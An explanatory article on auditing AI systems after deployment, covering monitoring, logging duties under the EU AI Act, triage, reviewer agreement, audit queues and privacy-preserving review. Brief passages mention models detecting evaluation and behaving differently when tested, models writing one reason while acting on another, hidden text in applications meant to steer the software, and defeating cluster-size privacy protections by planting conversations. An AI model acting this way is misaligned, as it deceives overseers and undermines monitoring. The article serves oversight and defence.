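# Auditing AI systems after deployment: review pipelines, reporting dashboards, audit queues and the test for compliance theatre

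## What is post-deployment auditing, and who does it?

Post-deployment auditing means using evidence to check an AI system already in use against a stated standard and reporting a conclusion, much as accountants do for a company's books. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in more auditing being done.

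A benefits office might use an AI assistant to process applications for unemployment benefit. The software compares each applicant's record with the rules and recommends to a case handler whether to pay, how much and for how long. The company that built the software is its provider, and the office that uses it is the deployer. The European Commission lists such a system as an example of "high-risk" AI under the EU's AI Act, because it evaluates a person's eligibility and recommends granting or denying the benefit. A chatbot that answers a handler's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is not subject to the stricter rules as long as the handler must review what it returns. Those rules do not apply yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (Pala, 2026,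 *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

### Why testing before release falls short

Providers test their systems before release, and the tests find faults. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American government testing institutes found in unreleased models and the developers then fixed. But a test happens once, in a controlled setting, on cases somebody thought of in advance.

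Generative AI models often produce different outputs from the same input, so a fault may show up only occasionally. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives this variability as its first reason for measuring systems after release. Suppose the assistant misapplies the rule on part-time earnings in one application in a thousand. A test on 300 applications then has a 74% chance of showing no such error (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but an office that handles 200,000 applications a year will meet the error about 200 times.

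No test before release, however big, covers what changes afterwards. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that data drifts, people adjust their behaviour to a system's outputs, and new uses appear that nobody planned. At a benefits office, for example, parliament might raise the earnings limit, or a factory closure might bring in hundreds of applicants of a kind that was rare in the test data. The provider may also update the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks for the same reasons. They want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail.

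The model is also only one part of what the office runs. A scanner turns paper forms into text, a database supplies past earnings, and a handler with forty files to clear by five o'clock decides how closely to check the recommendation. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, measures only the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat such a partial measurement as a verdict on the whole system. Auditing research has been slow to cover systems in use. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems, only 51.7% of the articles discussed the deployment stage.

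Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so these models may behave differently in tests than in use.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

At one of the workshops behind the paper by Rao and colleagues, a participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The researchers recorded it as an open question. It is open in ordinary usage because people use both words for almost any kind of checking. The benefits office example helps to distinguish the two.

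Monitoring measures a system in use, continuously or repeatedly, but does not judge it. Staff at the office might plot the share of applications that the assistant recommends refusing each week. If that share rises from 18% to 27% in March, the software may have gone wrong or the office may have had a run of ineligible applicants, and staff cannot tell which from the chart alone.

An audit judges decisions against a standard. An auditor uses the monitoring chart to decide where to look, draws 400 of the March refusals, decides each one again from the file under the benefit regulations, and finds 36 wrong. The auditor then reports that the office has exceeded its own 2% limit. This is a finding, a documented conclusion that something falls short of the standard.

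Incident reporting starts from a single incident, an event in which a system in use caused harm or broke a rule that a reporting scheme defines. For example, software misreads the date on a certificate, a claimant goes unpaid for two months, and the office notifies the responsible authority. The notice may describe one failure in great detail, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

A regulatory inspection is a broad check of whether a whole system complies with the law, generally done by an official body that can compel cooperation. The data protection authority might demand the assistant's logs and the contract with the provider, watch case handlers to see how often they overrule the software, and order changes. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes this from a much narrower exercise also called an audit, which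 tests one hypothesis, such as racial bias, by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. An outsider can run the narrow test without permission, but an inspection needs legal powers or the organisation's consent. In 2020 the Institute found that regulators had no developed method for inspecting an algorithm.

### What NIST found missing

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, is the fullest official survey of the subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026. The center's staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly by asking three language models to classify the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal officials, one for 26 invited outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. Those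 headcounts add up to 216, although the paper elsewhere gives a total above 250. Participants criticised the draft categories, two reviewers sorted all their comments, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

Six categories came out of this. The questions below are NIST's, shortened; the examples apply them to the benefits office.

| Category | Question | What the office might measure |
|---|---|---|
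| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of recommendations that appeals later overturn |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime; time per application |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often handlers accept a recommendation without opening the file |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Applications with hidden text meant to steer the software |
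| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Refusal letters that lack the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups stop applying |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more, and security less, than the literature did. Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected how people and these systems work together.

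Across all six categories, the main complaint was that practitioners lack trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor, that they did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and that there was no plan for responding to anomalies. Often the correct answer needed to check an output was unavailable or arrived late. In a benefits office, for example, an appeal can take months to show that a refusal was wrong.

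The findings are testimony about what practitioners believe they lack, and do not measure how well anyone's monitoring works. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller ones.

The lack of agreed standards is a bigger problem for auditors than for people who monitor. A chart of refusal rates is useful even if nobody has agreed on the right rate, but an audit without an agreed standard can reach two opposite verdicts. The best-known case, which Vadlamani and colleagues retell, is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant in the US criminal justice system is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants, because those who did not go on to reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer,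 used the same data to argue that the scores were fair because they were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing tool that supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which definition should count.

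### Who does the checking, and what they can see

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on their access to the system, which the field sorts into three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the system's internals, such as samples from internal logs or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. White-box access gives them full access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), architecture and training data. Vadlamani and colleagues match these levels to five kinds of auditor.

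| Who | Usual access | What they could check about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | Full internals | Training data, test results, effects of a model update |
| Third-party auditors | Partial documents and logs | Whether the provider's tests support its claims |
| Regulators | Partial, or full where the law allows | Compliance with benefits, privacy and equality law |
| Outside researchers and civil society | Outputs only | Different treatment of applicants who differ in one respect |
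| Users and people affected | Outputs only | The decision in their own case |

A third-party auditor here is one from outside both the audited organisation and its customers. The table somewhat overstates internal teams' access. The provider's staff can inspect the model but do not see what happens at the handler's desk. Staff at the benefits office are internal to the deployer, but the office may have bought a service whose workings they cannot see.

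The evidence is divided in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information used in post-deployment monitoring into data on how customers have integrated and used a model, data on use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. The assistant's provider would hold most of the first kind and the benefits office most of the second. The third is scattered among claimants, welfare advisers and appeal tribunals. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, argue that governments should collect and link all three, because only the combination can show that a use of AI caused an effect. That seems right for the benefits office, where records of a rise in hardship and of a change in the software would otherwise be in separate files.

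However, people with no inside access to a system also notice problems that automated checks miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Cloud engineering is very different from welfare administration, so the figure will not transfer, but it shows that human reports matter even in an industry that is unusually good at automated monitoring.

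Outsiders with black-box access have also got companies to change their products. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through commercial face-classification services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that all three did worst on darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for that group had fallen by 17.7–30.4%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Institute reports no comparison group, and the companies might have improved their software anyway. Raji and Buolamwini thought it mattered that the audit had named the companies and compared them side by side. This kind of audit finds only the faults researchers think to test for, so a clean result on gender would not have ruled out others.

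### From a recorded event to a repair

Reviewers can seldom read every case, so automated checks or staff who notice a problem flag some for review. Three quantities describe how well this works. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly violations; if two in every hundred of the assistant's recommendations break the rules, it is 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that a check flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true violations. When the base rate is low, even a very sensitive check can have poor precision.

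Finding and correcting an error takes five steps. First, the office must record what the assistant received, what it recommended and what the handler then decided. Staff or software then select cases to review and place them in an audit queue, the ordered list of cases waiting for a reviewer. A reviewer compares each case with the standard and writes up a finding if it falls short. The office reports the findings to people who can act on them, such as its managers, the provider or a regulator. One of them must then correct the fault.

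A fault lost at one step never reaches the next, so the losses compound. If each of five steps passes on 90% of the faults that reach it, the chain corrects about 59% of all faults (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), although no single step looks bad.

Vadlamani and colleagues note that a live system has to be fixed quickly and while it is running, which rules out retraining the whole model. The benefits office might instead have human staff handle applicants with part-time earnings until the provider has repaired the assistant.

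## How does a case get from a system's logs to a reviewer's decision?

Suppose a woman who has lost one of her two cleaning jobs applies for unemployment benefit on 9 April. She still earns €560 a month from the other job. Parliament raised the earnings limit from €500 to €600 on 1 April, so she qualifies, but the benefits office's AI assistant recommends refusing her and the case handler accepts the recommendation. She complains on 2 May, and a reviewer opens her file on 13 May.

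The reviewer can quickly see that €560 is less than €600, but finding out why the office got it wrong is harder. The scanner might have misread her payslip, the earnings database might still have listed the job she lost, or the handler might have pressed the wrong button. Without a record of what each part did, the reviewer can correct her case but can't find other people with the same problem.

### What the log has to hold

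A log is the record that a system writes automatically as it runs. For this case it needs seven fields.

| Field | Entry for this application | What the reviewer can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application form; scanned payslip, read as €560 | Whether the scanner read the payslip correctly |
| Output | "Refuse: earnings above the limit" | What the handler saw |
| Model and prompt version | Model release of 20 March; prompt 14 | Whether an update preceded the error |
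| Tools called | Earnings database; rulebook search, which returned last year's page | Which facts and rules the model worked from |
| User or agent identifier | Handler 212 | Whom to ask |
| Time | 9 April, 16:52 | Which rules were in force |
| Human override | None; accepted after 40 seconds | Whether the handler is likely to have checked |

The reviewer can find the cause of the error in the tool calls. When the limit changed, somebody added a new page to the electronic rulebook that the assistant searches but forgot to delete the old one. The assistant usually retrieves the new page but sometimes the old one. The reviewer could not have found this cause from the input and output alone, and an engineer who reran the application the next morning would probably have got the right answer.

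*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves, also log the parameters of each tool call, its outcome, and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The reasoning gives a reviewer useful leads, but it is weaker evidence than the record of tool calls, because a model can write down one reason and act on another.

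None of this records what people decided about the system. *Model cards*, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, describe a model at a single point in time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a chronological ledger that runs from the choice of a model through testing and deployment to incidents, and includes decisions as well as events. At the benefits office, it would record who approved the rulebook change. So far, the design is supported by a prototype and some worked scenarios.

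The people whose mistakes a log records often have the password to it, so both of these publications call for tamper-evident logs, in which any alteration leaves a trace. In a common method, software gives every entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes "40 seconds" to "9 minutes", that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the office should send the latest one each day to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. The method can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that the system logged everything.

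Permanent records also conflict with privacy. *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's requirements for agencies that use AI, lists as a security measure that an authorised user can completely delete any data the model received or generated. An office can keep a permanent record and still allow deletion if it chains only the fingerprints and stores the payslips separately. When it deletes a payslip, the fingerprint remains and the chain stays intact.

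### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires high-risk systems such as the assistant to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The relevant events are those that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, or monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. There is no such list for benefits systems, so a provider could leave the rulebook page out of its logs and still argue that it had complied.

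Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 (European Commission) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months is a short time to keep logs of benefits decisions. If the woman has to appeal and a tribunal hears her case in December, an office that keeps logs only for the six-month minimum will have deleted hers in October. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, which arguably obliges the office to keep logs until the time for appeals has run out.

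The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including these three articles, but left the articles' wording unchanged. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the assistant, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late.

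The Act applies to systems already in service before those dates only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An office that already runs the assistant and never significantly redesigns it may therefore have no duty under these articles to keep logs until then. The duty could start earlier if a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

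The logging duty may not cover software used alongside the assistant. According to the European Commission, a tool that only recommends which official should assess an application falls outside the high-risk category for benefits. If such a tool had sent every part-time worker's application to one overloaded team, Article 12 might not require those assignments to be logged.

A log is also of little use if nobody can find it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

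### Where cases come from

The office learned of this error from a complaint. It has four other sources of cases, and they catch different things.

Automated classifiers, which score each case and flag the suspicious ones, are the only source of cases for review that can cover all 200,000 applications a year. A simple check could recompute every decision from the payslip and the limit. It would catch the error if its own copy of the limit were up to date, but somebody who forgot to update one page could easily forget to update the check too.

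The office can directly estimate how common errors are only from a random sample, because random sampling picks cases regardless of how they look. For the same reason, a random sample will often miss a rare fault, as tests before release do. The office calculates separately how many cases to read and in what order.

People who complain know their own circumstances better than any database does. But the woman complained only because a colleague had told her about the new limit, and others in her position will have received the same letter and not complained. *Statement 38* expects agencies to let people contest outcomes, to consider anonymous channels, and to check whether some groups are missing from a system's users. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, which matters because people can't complain about software they don't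 know exists.

Staff see many recommendations and may be the first to notice a pattern. However, a handler who reports that the assistant has been applying the wrong limit also admits to having accepted its advice, so anonymous reporting may help here too.

Outside researchers cannot see the woman's file. With the office's permission, they could submit invented applications that differ only in earnings, say €490, €560 and €610, to find the earnings level at which the assistant starts refusing. They would have to repeat the test many times because the assistant only sometimes retrieves the old page.

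There is no agreed mix of these sources. According to Rao and colleagues, the field's unsettled questions include how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring and how to reduce the burden on users.

### Triage and routing

Triage decides how serious a case looks and who should have it, before anybody has established the facts. The office might use four levels:

| Level | Example | Who handles it | Who may stop what |
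|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clumsy sentence in a letter, with the decision correct | Any reviewer, monthly | Nobody needs to |
| 2 | One wrong decision that the office can reverse | One reviewer, with a second to check | The reviewer may suspend that decision |
| 3 | Wrong decisions with a shared cause, still occurring | Two reviewers and the systems team | The service manager may withdraw the assistant from the affected group |
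| 4 | Mass loss of income, or a leak of claimants' files | The duty officer, at once | The duty officer may switch the assistant off before any review |

The person doing triage writes down the severity level, the reason for it, the time and their own name. The woman's complaint starts at level 2, but if her rent is due on Friday, it can sensibly go ahead of a level 3 case with no deadline. The recorded reason matters most if somebody later has to explain why a complaint sat for three weeks.

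Different faults also need different people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A designer who watches many cases for declining accuracy, and eventually retrains the system, provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order retraining provides compliance oversight.

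The framework's fuller example concerns software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, a clinical safety officer monitors the software for drift, and the hospital sets aside time for the review and gives front-line and senior doctors a way to talk to each other. The example is an illustration and the framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, so neither shows that hospitals organised this way catch more errors. The framework is still useful for checking a routing plan. The benefits office has handlers for the first layer and perhaps a compliance officer for the third. If nobody there looks across cases, the office will correct the woman's refusal but leave the old page in the rulebook.

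### A second opinion and a disagreement

The first reviewer reads the file and finds that the assistant applied the old limit, that the refusal was wrong, and that the office owes her benefit from 9 April. The written finding cites the regulation and the log entry so someone else can check it.

A second reviewer then decides the same case without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, since he might defer to it. He reaches the opposite conclusion, writing that the refusal was right because the payslip is for March, when the limit was still €500.

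Both reviewers have read the file correctly, but they disagree over whether to use the limit in force when she earned the money or when she applied. The reviewers' guidance does not cover the point, so the case goes to an adjudicator, here a benefits lawyer, who rules that the date of application counts. The adjudicator writes down the ruling and its reasons and adds them to the guidance so that the next two reviewers don't have the same argument.

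Researchers who screen documents use much the same procedure. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, two reviewers voted on whether each document belonged in the study. After every hundred documents, three people met to discuss and resolve any split or "maybe" votes.

### How much do reviewers agree?

To find out whether its reviewers generally apply the same standard, the office can give two of them the same 1,000 cases and compare their answers. A single disagreement is too little evidence to tell.

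| | B marks a violation | B marks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks a violation** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A marks none** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 980 of 1,000 cases, or 98%, but in 970 of those neither marked a violation. Of the 30 cases that at least one of them marked as a violation, they agree on only 10.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. Each reviewer marks 2% of the cases. If they did so at random and independently, both would mark a case 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both would pass it 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). Chance alone would thus produce 96.08% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually achieve:

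κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. These reviewers get about halfway.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each reviewer says yes. The two reviewers for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents. Kappa would be 0.64 if each had voted to include half of them, but zero if each had voted to include only one in ten, because chance alone would then produce 82% agreement.

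Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the same reviewers received 1,000 cases from a queue full of flagged files, and both marked 490, both passed 490, and each marked 10 that the other passed. They would again disagree on 20 cases and agree on 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. An office will usually get a higher kappa on its flagged cases than on a random sample, so it should report the table along with the kappa.

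The table also shows a problem with sending a case to a second reviewer only if the first has found a violation, which is a common way to save time. If A goes first, B checks A's 20 cases and disputes half of them, but the 10 cases that only B would have marked are closed without a second look. A second reviewer should therefore also read some of the cases that the first one passed.

High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. If the office had trained everyone from last year's rulebook, A and B would have agreed that the woman's refusal was correct.

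### Escalation, stopping and closure

After the ruling, the reviewer searches the logs for every application since 1 April in which the assistant retrieved the old page. The reviewer finds 23 people who earn between €500 and €600 and were refused, about one in a thousand of the 23,000 who applied. The fault is still producing wrong refusals, so the reviewer raises the case to level 3, records why, and passes it to the service manager.

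If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, Article 26 requires it to suspend the system and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer has a separate duty to report serious incidents. Although these duties fall on the organisation, a particular person has to suspend the system, and Article 26 requires that the people overseeing it have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

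The IAPP warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It would rather see a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. *Statement 38* also says that operators should understand when, why and how to intervene.

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe what happens when an institution tries to settle such matters late. They followed two AI tools in a large public school system, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. Both were technically promising but stalled before wider use. One obstacle for the photograph tool was the availability of staff to whom schools could refer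 the children it flagged. Before the reading tool could spread, internal reviewers demanded formal referral routes, restrictions on who could see a child's risk score, and limits on how long the schools kept the data.

Legara and colleagues conclude that human review becomes "nominal" without qualified reviewers and clear authority to override. Their evidence comes from two projects, too few to establish how often this happens, and they belong to the kind of institution they describe. But Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Handler 212, who accepted the refusal in 40 seconds with a pile of other files waiting, may be an example.

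The service manager at the benefits office sends all applicants with part-time earnings to human staff, and somebody deletes the old page. The office decides the woman's application and the 23 others again and pays the arrears.

The closing entry records the cause, the correction, the people affected, who approved the outcome and a date for a check. A month later the reviewer searches the logs again for the old page, finds nothing, and closes the case. If the fault had been in the provider's software, the case would have stayed open until the provider supplied a fix and the office tested it.

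### When reviewers may not read the file

The file a reviewer reads holds the woman's wages and bank details, and perhaps a doctor's note. *Statement 38* allows only authorised users to carry out human review. An office that lets more people into its logs can find more faults, but it also exposes more private information.

One response is to have software analyze the conversations and show people only a summary. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built to do this. The system applies an AI model to millions of conversations and reports broad patterns of use, much as Google Trends does for web searches. Anthropic used it to find the most common tasks on Claude.ai and to compare how speakers of different languages use Claude.

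*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the method in four stages. First, a model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each cluster. Next, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or users; a typical minimum is 50 conversations. Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (names, places or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general information).

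*CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information despite these protections. The third stage requires at least 50 conversations so that one person is hidden among 49 others, but it might fail if somebody has planted the other 49. The first and last stages depend on a model following its instructions, which is a weaker safeguard than never collecting the data.

The minimum cluster size that keeps rare individuals hidden also hides rare faults from an auditor. The benefits office wrongly refuses about four part-time workers a week. Even if software grouped them all into one cluster, it would take about three months to reach 50, and until then the system would discard the cluster as too small. Clio-style summaries are a form of monitoring because they can direct attention to a pattern, but a reviewer still needs the file to make a finding.

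A stricter response is to store nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a *zero data retention* contract, under which the company does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Its safety systems can still check each exchange as it happens, but OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several exchanges. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues from the company's own experience of misuse that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, and some use credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

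The two companies at first drew different conclusions about data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models with OpenAI's plan to receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under the 30-day rule and describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers.

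The approaches have since converged. Anthropic's new arrangement lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends what it flags to the customer's staff, so no human reviewer is needed at Anthropic. OpenAI's version also requires storage that the customer controls, according to its developer documentation.

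This moves review to the customer's own staff. Anthropic says that banks and other regulated firms wanted this because their staff already have clearance to see confidential material. The arrangement suits cases in which an outsider has stolen a customer's credentials, but it works less well when the customer's own managers are misusing the model, because the flag then goes to the organisation with most reason to ignore it. Anthropic's announcement quotes many satisfied customers but gives no figures on how many flags are real or on what the detection misses.

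### When several firms hold the pieces

The benefits office doesn't hold all the evidence itself. The scanning firm has the image of the payslip, the provider has the prompt and the rulebook search, and a separate company may run the underlying model. If that company keeps data for 30 days, it deleted its copy of the woman's exchange on 9 May, four days before the reviewer opened her file. Under zero retention, it never kept a copy. The provider or the office therefore has to keep the full record.

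Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the main difficulties of monitoring. When several agents work together, the *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever operates the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. For the assistant, this would normally be the provider. Each request should keep the same case number as it passes from one firm's system to the next, so that a reviewer can put the log entries in order.

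Contracts have to secure access to suppliers' information and systems in advance. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the company behind the model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Customers can also lose a service altogether. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* recounts how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. An office that lost its service this way would still have to answer the appeals it received, using whatever logs it had kept.

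## Which cases should reviewers see first, and how many must they read?

The benefits office receives about 800 applications on a working day, and a few reviewers could read a useful share of them. A public chatbot service might handle 1,000,000 conversations a day. Suppose 100 of those break its rules, for example because the chatbot helps a user stalk a former partner. Reviewers can't read a million conversations a day, so the service runs an automated monitor over all of them and puts the flagged ones into an audit queue.

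### Why most flags are false

If a monitor with 90% sensitivity checks a million conversations a day and 100 of them contain violations, it flags 90 of those. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also wrongly flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Reviewers therefore receive about 5,090 cases a day, and fewer than 2% of them are real violations.

Precision is low mostly because violations are rare. If 1 conversation in 100 broke the rules, instead of 1 in 10,000, the same monitor would flag about 13,950 conversations, and 9,000 of them (65%) would be actual violations.

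If a reviewer reads 100 cases a day, the service needs 51 reviewers to keep up. Services often save labour by running a second, more expensive check on only the flagged cases. Suppose this check passes on 80% of the real violations it receives and 5% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Cases left | Real violations among them | Violations lost so far | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
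| After the monitor | 5,090 | 90 | 10 | 51 |
| After the second filter | 322 | 72 | 28 | 4 |

The second filter cuts the staff from 51 to 4 but raises the number of violations that no person sees from 10 a day to 28. A service would probably accept this trade-off for spam but might not for death threats.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured the trade-off between workload and detection on 149 recorded runs of AI agents, 81 of them unsafe. An AI auditor that checked every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Adding a lightweight filter to choose which actions the auditor checked cut its workload by about 71%. Detection fell to 72.8% and false alarms to 5.9%.

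In that test the gated auditor raised 59 correct alarms and 4 false ones, but more than half of the runs were unsafe. At the same rates, if 100 of a million daily runs were unsafe, it would raise about 73 correct alarms and 59,000 false ones a day. Precision measured on a balanced test is therefore of little use for planning a queue. The real number of false alarms could be quite different, since 68 safe runs are too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely.

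### How long a case waits

If the service has only the monitor and hires 20 reviewers instead of 51, they read 2,000 cases a day and the backlog grows by about 3,090 a day. After 30 days about 92,700 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the queue will wait more than six weeks.

Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the number that arrive per day times the average number of days each one waits. A manager can therefore calculate the average wait without timing individual cases. If 5,000 cases are pending and the team takes in and clears 500 a day, the average wait is ten days.

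The law applies to a queue whose arrivals and departures balance over time. With 20 reviewers, the chatbot service's cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, so the waiting time keeps growing. The law also gives only the average wait. An average of ten days could mean that every case waits ten days, or that urgent cases wait one day and the rest nearly three weeks.

Fast-growing services soon run into this, because doubling the number of users generally doubles the number of flags. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling human-driven monitoring to keep pace with rapid rollouts among the barriers to every kind of monitoring.

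### Which case to read next

Reviewers can read only 2,000 of the day's 5,090 flagged cases, so they need a rule for choosing. The simplest is first come, first served. It is easy to explain and nobody can jump the queue, but it ignores how serious each case is. Reviewers would find about 35 of each day's 90 flagged violations, with longer delays as the backlog grew.

They could instead start with the cases the monitor scores highest. If the scores are reasonably accurate, the top 2,000 might hold 75 of the 90 violations. Low-scoring cases may then never reach a reviewer, because new cases with higher scores keep moving ahead of them in the queue.

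How much this ordering helps depends on how the score performs at the top of the list. AU-ROC, a common measure of how well a score separates right from wrong answers across the whole ranking, obscures this. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) criticises it for giving as much weight to reviewing 80% of cases as to reviewing 5%. The study ranked AI models' answers by signals from inside the model. When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, this ranking increased the number of errors caught in all six settings that resembled the training data. An office would have to repeat the validation for its own model and task.

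Barach's (2026) *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports a much larger saving in reading. Barach trained a model on US census records as a stand-in for hiring software, then rescored each person as if they belonged to the favoured sex, race and age groups. Anyone whose rejection became an acceptance counted as harmed. Reading the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when reading the same number at random. The advantage shrank further down the list, and finding 90% of the harmed people required reading 54% of all decisions.

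The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the same rescoring produces both the ranking and the definition of harm. An auditor who could rescore every decision could just list the ones that change. The comparison also leaves out any unfairness that the rescoring doesn't detect, and it used Barach's own model rather than a working hiring system.

A third rule ranks cases by expected harm, which is the chance that a case is real times the harm if it is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one conversation contains an insult, and a 5% chance that the user in another is planning to poison somebody. If the service rates a poisoning as 100 times as bad as an insult, the scores are 0.6 and 5, and the reviewer opens the second conversation first. Someone has to choose the number 100, and the service should write it down so that others can dispute it.

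Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add two more considerations, whether the reviewer can correct the error and how long the review takes:

review value = (chance of error × ease of correction × impact) / cost of review

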